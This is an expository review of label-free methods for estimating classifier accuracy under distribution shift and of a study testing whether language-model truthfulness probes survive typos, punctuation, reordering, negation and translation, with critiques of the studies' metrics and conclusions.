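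If a network recognises wolves by snow, photographs of huskies in snow could land well inside the wolf cluster, even if no attacker has altered them. No label-free method can rule this out, because two test sets could produce the same activations and predictions but have different true labels. These methods work only if new errors affect the activations and predictions in the same way as the errors used for calibration.

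### Do you need the activations at all?

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 label-free measures that use only a network's output scores. The dispersion score was not among them. The nuclear norm, which combines how confident the predictions are with how widely they spread over the classes, did best on average. To compute it, you make a table of predicted probabilities with a row for each image and a column for each class. The table's singular values measure how far its rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. You add these values up and divide by the largest total possible for a table of that size.

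With four images and two classes, the result is:

- 1 if the network is certain that two images are cats and two are dogs
- 0.71 if it is certain that all four are cats
- 0.5 if it gives both classes 50% for every image

The result is also 1 if the network labels two cats as dogs and two dogs as cats with complete certainty, so the nuclear norm, like the dispersion score, cannot detect swapped labels.

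On corrupted images from four benchmarks, the nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 with accuracy, compared with 0.863 for average confidence. Confidence often tracked accuracy well, but not reliably. For ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, its R² was 0.97 on one set of ImageNet corruptions and 0.54 on another, while the nuclear norm's was 0.97 or 0.98 on both.

Deng and colleagues also used the measures to rank different networks on a single unlabelled test set, which is what someone choosing a network needs. The nuclear norm's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, but no measure was best on every test set. On microscope slides from new hospitals, the nuclear norm scored 0.77 and a popular method based on confidence scored only 0.11. On CINIC, a collection of everyday images, the confidence method scored 0.95 and the nuclear norm 0.73.

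The nuclear norm works less well when some classes are much more common than others. If a network predicts "cat" for 90% of images, it may have collapsed onto that label, or 90% of the images may be cats. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, whereas average confidence continued to track accuracy.

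The nuclear norm can be computed without the activations, and its correlations are about as high as the dispersion score's. The two studies used different networks, so their figures don't show which is better, but a new measure of separation in hidden layers should at least outperform the nuclear norm on the same images before anyone uses it to predict accuracy. Activations are still useful when the outputs are irrelevant, as with roads. Xie and colleagues tried forming the groups with a clustering algorithm instead of predicted labels. This version works without a classifier, but it was less accurate, especially with many classes.

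### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Estimates can correlate highly with the true values and still be far off. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports the error in percentage points. Its methods need labelled images from the original conditions but none from the new ones.

One of these methods is average thresholded confidence. If a network classifies 80% of the original images correctly, you find the level that its confidence exceeds on 80% of all the original images. If its confidence exceeds that level on only 65% of the new images, you estimate that its accuracy on them is 65%.

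A single threshold works badly when some classes are much more common than others in training. Networks tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each predicted class. Over 197 shifts, this reduced the method's average error from 4.4 to 3.5 percentage points, and from 4.5 to 2.9 points in a version that first rescales the confidences.

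All but seven of these shifts were artificial corruptions, and the seven real ones were collections of skin photographs from other institutions. The methods did far worse when the mix of classes changed. On a test set with only the two classes rarest in training, separate settings for each class reduced the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimates to be useful in most decisions.

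### True and false statements, reworded

In text, researchers can change the wording of a statement without changing what it claims. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, used this to test whether language models keep true and false statements apart. They studied ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and four datasets:

- True-False, which consists of simple statements about topics such as cities and animals
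- OpenBookQA, whose science questions need some reasoning
- TruthfulQA, which is about common misconceptions
- MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects

For the last three, they paired each question with one of its possible answers and treated the pair as a statement.

Haller and colleagues used three methods to separate true statements from false ones. The first two, a linear probe and a small neural network, used the activations of the statement's last token. The third, P(True), asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

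They then altered the statements in five ways. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes for every altered version, more than 2,000 in all.

To put the alterations on one scale, Haller and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. They use perplexity to estimate how unlike the training data a statement is, and checked this with an OLMo model whose training data is public. Higher-perplexity versions of the statements tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

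On the original True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The AUC fell as typos, punctuation and unusual word order raised the statements' perplexity.

Translation and negation did not fit this pattern. Translation clearly lowered the AUC but did not measurably raise perplexity. Negation lowered the AUC of P(True) but changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the two probes. Perplexity doesn't capture whatever makes a translated statement harder, although the paper's title attributes the weakness to "superficial resemblance".

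### Comparing the slopes

Haller and colleagues summarise each model's decline as the slope of a line fitted to AUC and perplexity. A more negative slope means a faster decline. The table gives the slopes obtained with the small neural network for six of the ten models.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
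| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that separability declines regardless of model and dataset. This holds for the Llama and OLMo models, but most Gemma slopes are close to zero and both Gemma slopes on MMLU are positive, with wide margins of error. The largest model has the steepest slopes here, but with P(True) its slope on True-False is flatter than that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama (−0.37 against −0.64), so the effect of size depends on the method.

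The units of the slopes are also unclear. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but with a single predictor, a fully standardised slope equals the correlation and can't be below −1. Values such as −5.30 would make sense if the slopes were changes in AUC, in hundredths, per unit of perplexity.

In that case, comparing slopes would be misleading whenever the starting perplexities differ. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, professional medicine starts with a perplexity of 5.0 and an AUC of 0.77, while electrical engineering starts at 19.3 and 0.64. If an alteration doubled both perplexities and removed the same share of each topic's AUC above the chance level of 0.5, the slope for medicine would be about seven times as steep, although neither topic would be more fragile in any useful sense. The reported slopes, −2.25 and −0.20, differ by a factor of 11.

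Haller and colleagues were surprised to find that topics with lower perplexity, and so presumably better coverage in training, were not more robust. Much of that finding could come from using raw perplexity. Taking the logarithm would help, because a doubling would then count equally for every topic. The choice of scale doesn't affect the main result, that AUC falls within a single model as the alterations get heavier.

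### Questions the model answers correctly

To test whether AUC declined only on questions the model couldn't answer, Haller and colleagues selected the MMLU questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly in an ordinary test. AUC was higher on these questions but declined about as fast as on the full set. The slopes for the selected questions and the full set were −0.67 and −0.53 with the neural network, and −0.67 and −0.59 with P(True).

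The model gave those correct answers to the original questions, not the altered ones. The result shows that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee robust separation, but it doesn't show that the model would still answer correctly once separation has weakened. Giving it the altered questions in the same multiple-choice format would show whether its accuracy falls at the same rate as separation.

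### Why retraining the probe matters

Earlier studies usually trained a probe on one set of statements and tested it on another. If such a probe fails, you can't tell whether the model no longer separates true from false or separates them along a different direction. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), and altering the statements moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe uses only the first coordinate, which is now 0 for every statement, so it does no better than chance. A new probe trained on the altered statements makes no mistakes, because the true and false statements are as far apart as before.

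Negation seems to change the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that existing truthfulness probes failed on negated statements. But retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, so the information was still there. A change of direction can't explain cases where even a retrained probe does worse, as with typos.

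This still doesn't prove that the information is gone. Haller and colleagues tested several layers but chose the best one using the original statements. Typos might delay the processing of a statement's meaning, so a later layer could be best for altered statements. The probes also used only the last token, but the relevant information may be spread over several. Choosing the layer again for each alteration, using examples kept out of the final test, would address the layer problem.

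A probe deployed as a lie detector or monitor will process typos and odd phrasing without being retrained for each, so it needs true and false statements to stay separated along the same direction. Retraining shows the best a probe could do if you knew the conditions in advance, but not whether a fixed probe will still work when they change.

### Have the alterations changed the content?

Random typos don't always preserve meaning, although Haller and colleagues describe their alterations as doing so. Changing one digit can make a true date false, and a few wrong letters can turn one name into another. The label would then be wrong, or there would be no right answer, and no model could keep its original AUC.

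A small amount of damage to the statements can noticeably lower the AUC, even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Suppose that a model separates all readable statements perfectly, but a fifth of the statements have become undecidable and get high or low scores at random. When a true statement is compared with a false one, the probability that they are in the right order is 1 if both are readable, 0.75 if one is undecidable, and 0.5 if both are. The AUC is therefore 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.90.

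The objection is weaker for punctuation, because stray marks leave every letter in place and a person can still read "Par,is is the cap.ital of Fra,nce". The AUC still fell as perplexity rose. But punctuation changes how the model splits words into tokens, so it may have failed to recognise the word "Paris", which would be a real weakness but would not mean it had lost the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

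Putting a sentence into an unusual word order also keeps all its words, if the software reorders them correctly. Translation can introduce errors, and a model may perform worse in French or Spanish than in English. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their alterations are unnatural. They would prefer ordinary paraphrases in less common wording, but find it hard to generate these automatically without changing the meaning.

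A human baseline would help show whether a probe does worse on altered statements because the changes removed information or because the representations are fragile. People who know the answers could judge a sample of the altered statements without seeing the originals. If their AUC stayed at 0.98 with five typos while the probe's fell to 0.80, the problem would lie in the model or the probe. If both fell to 0.80, the typos would have removed information needed to tell true from false.
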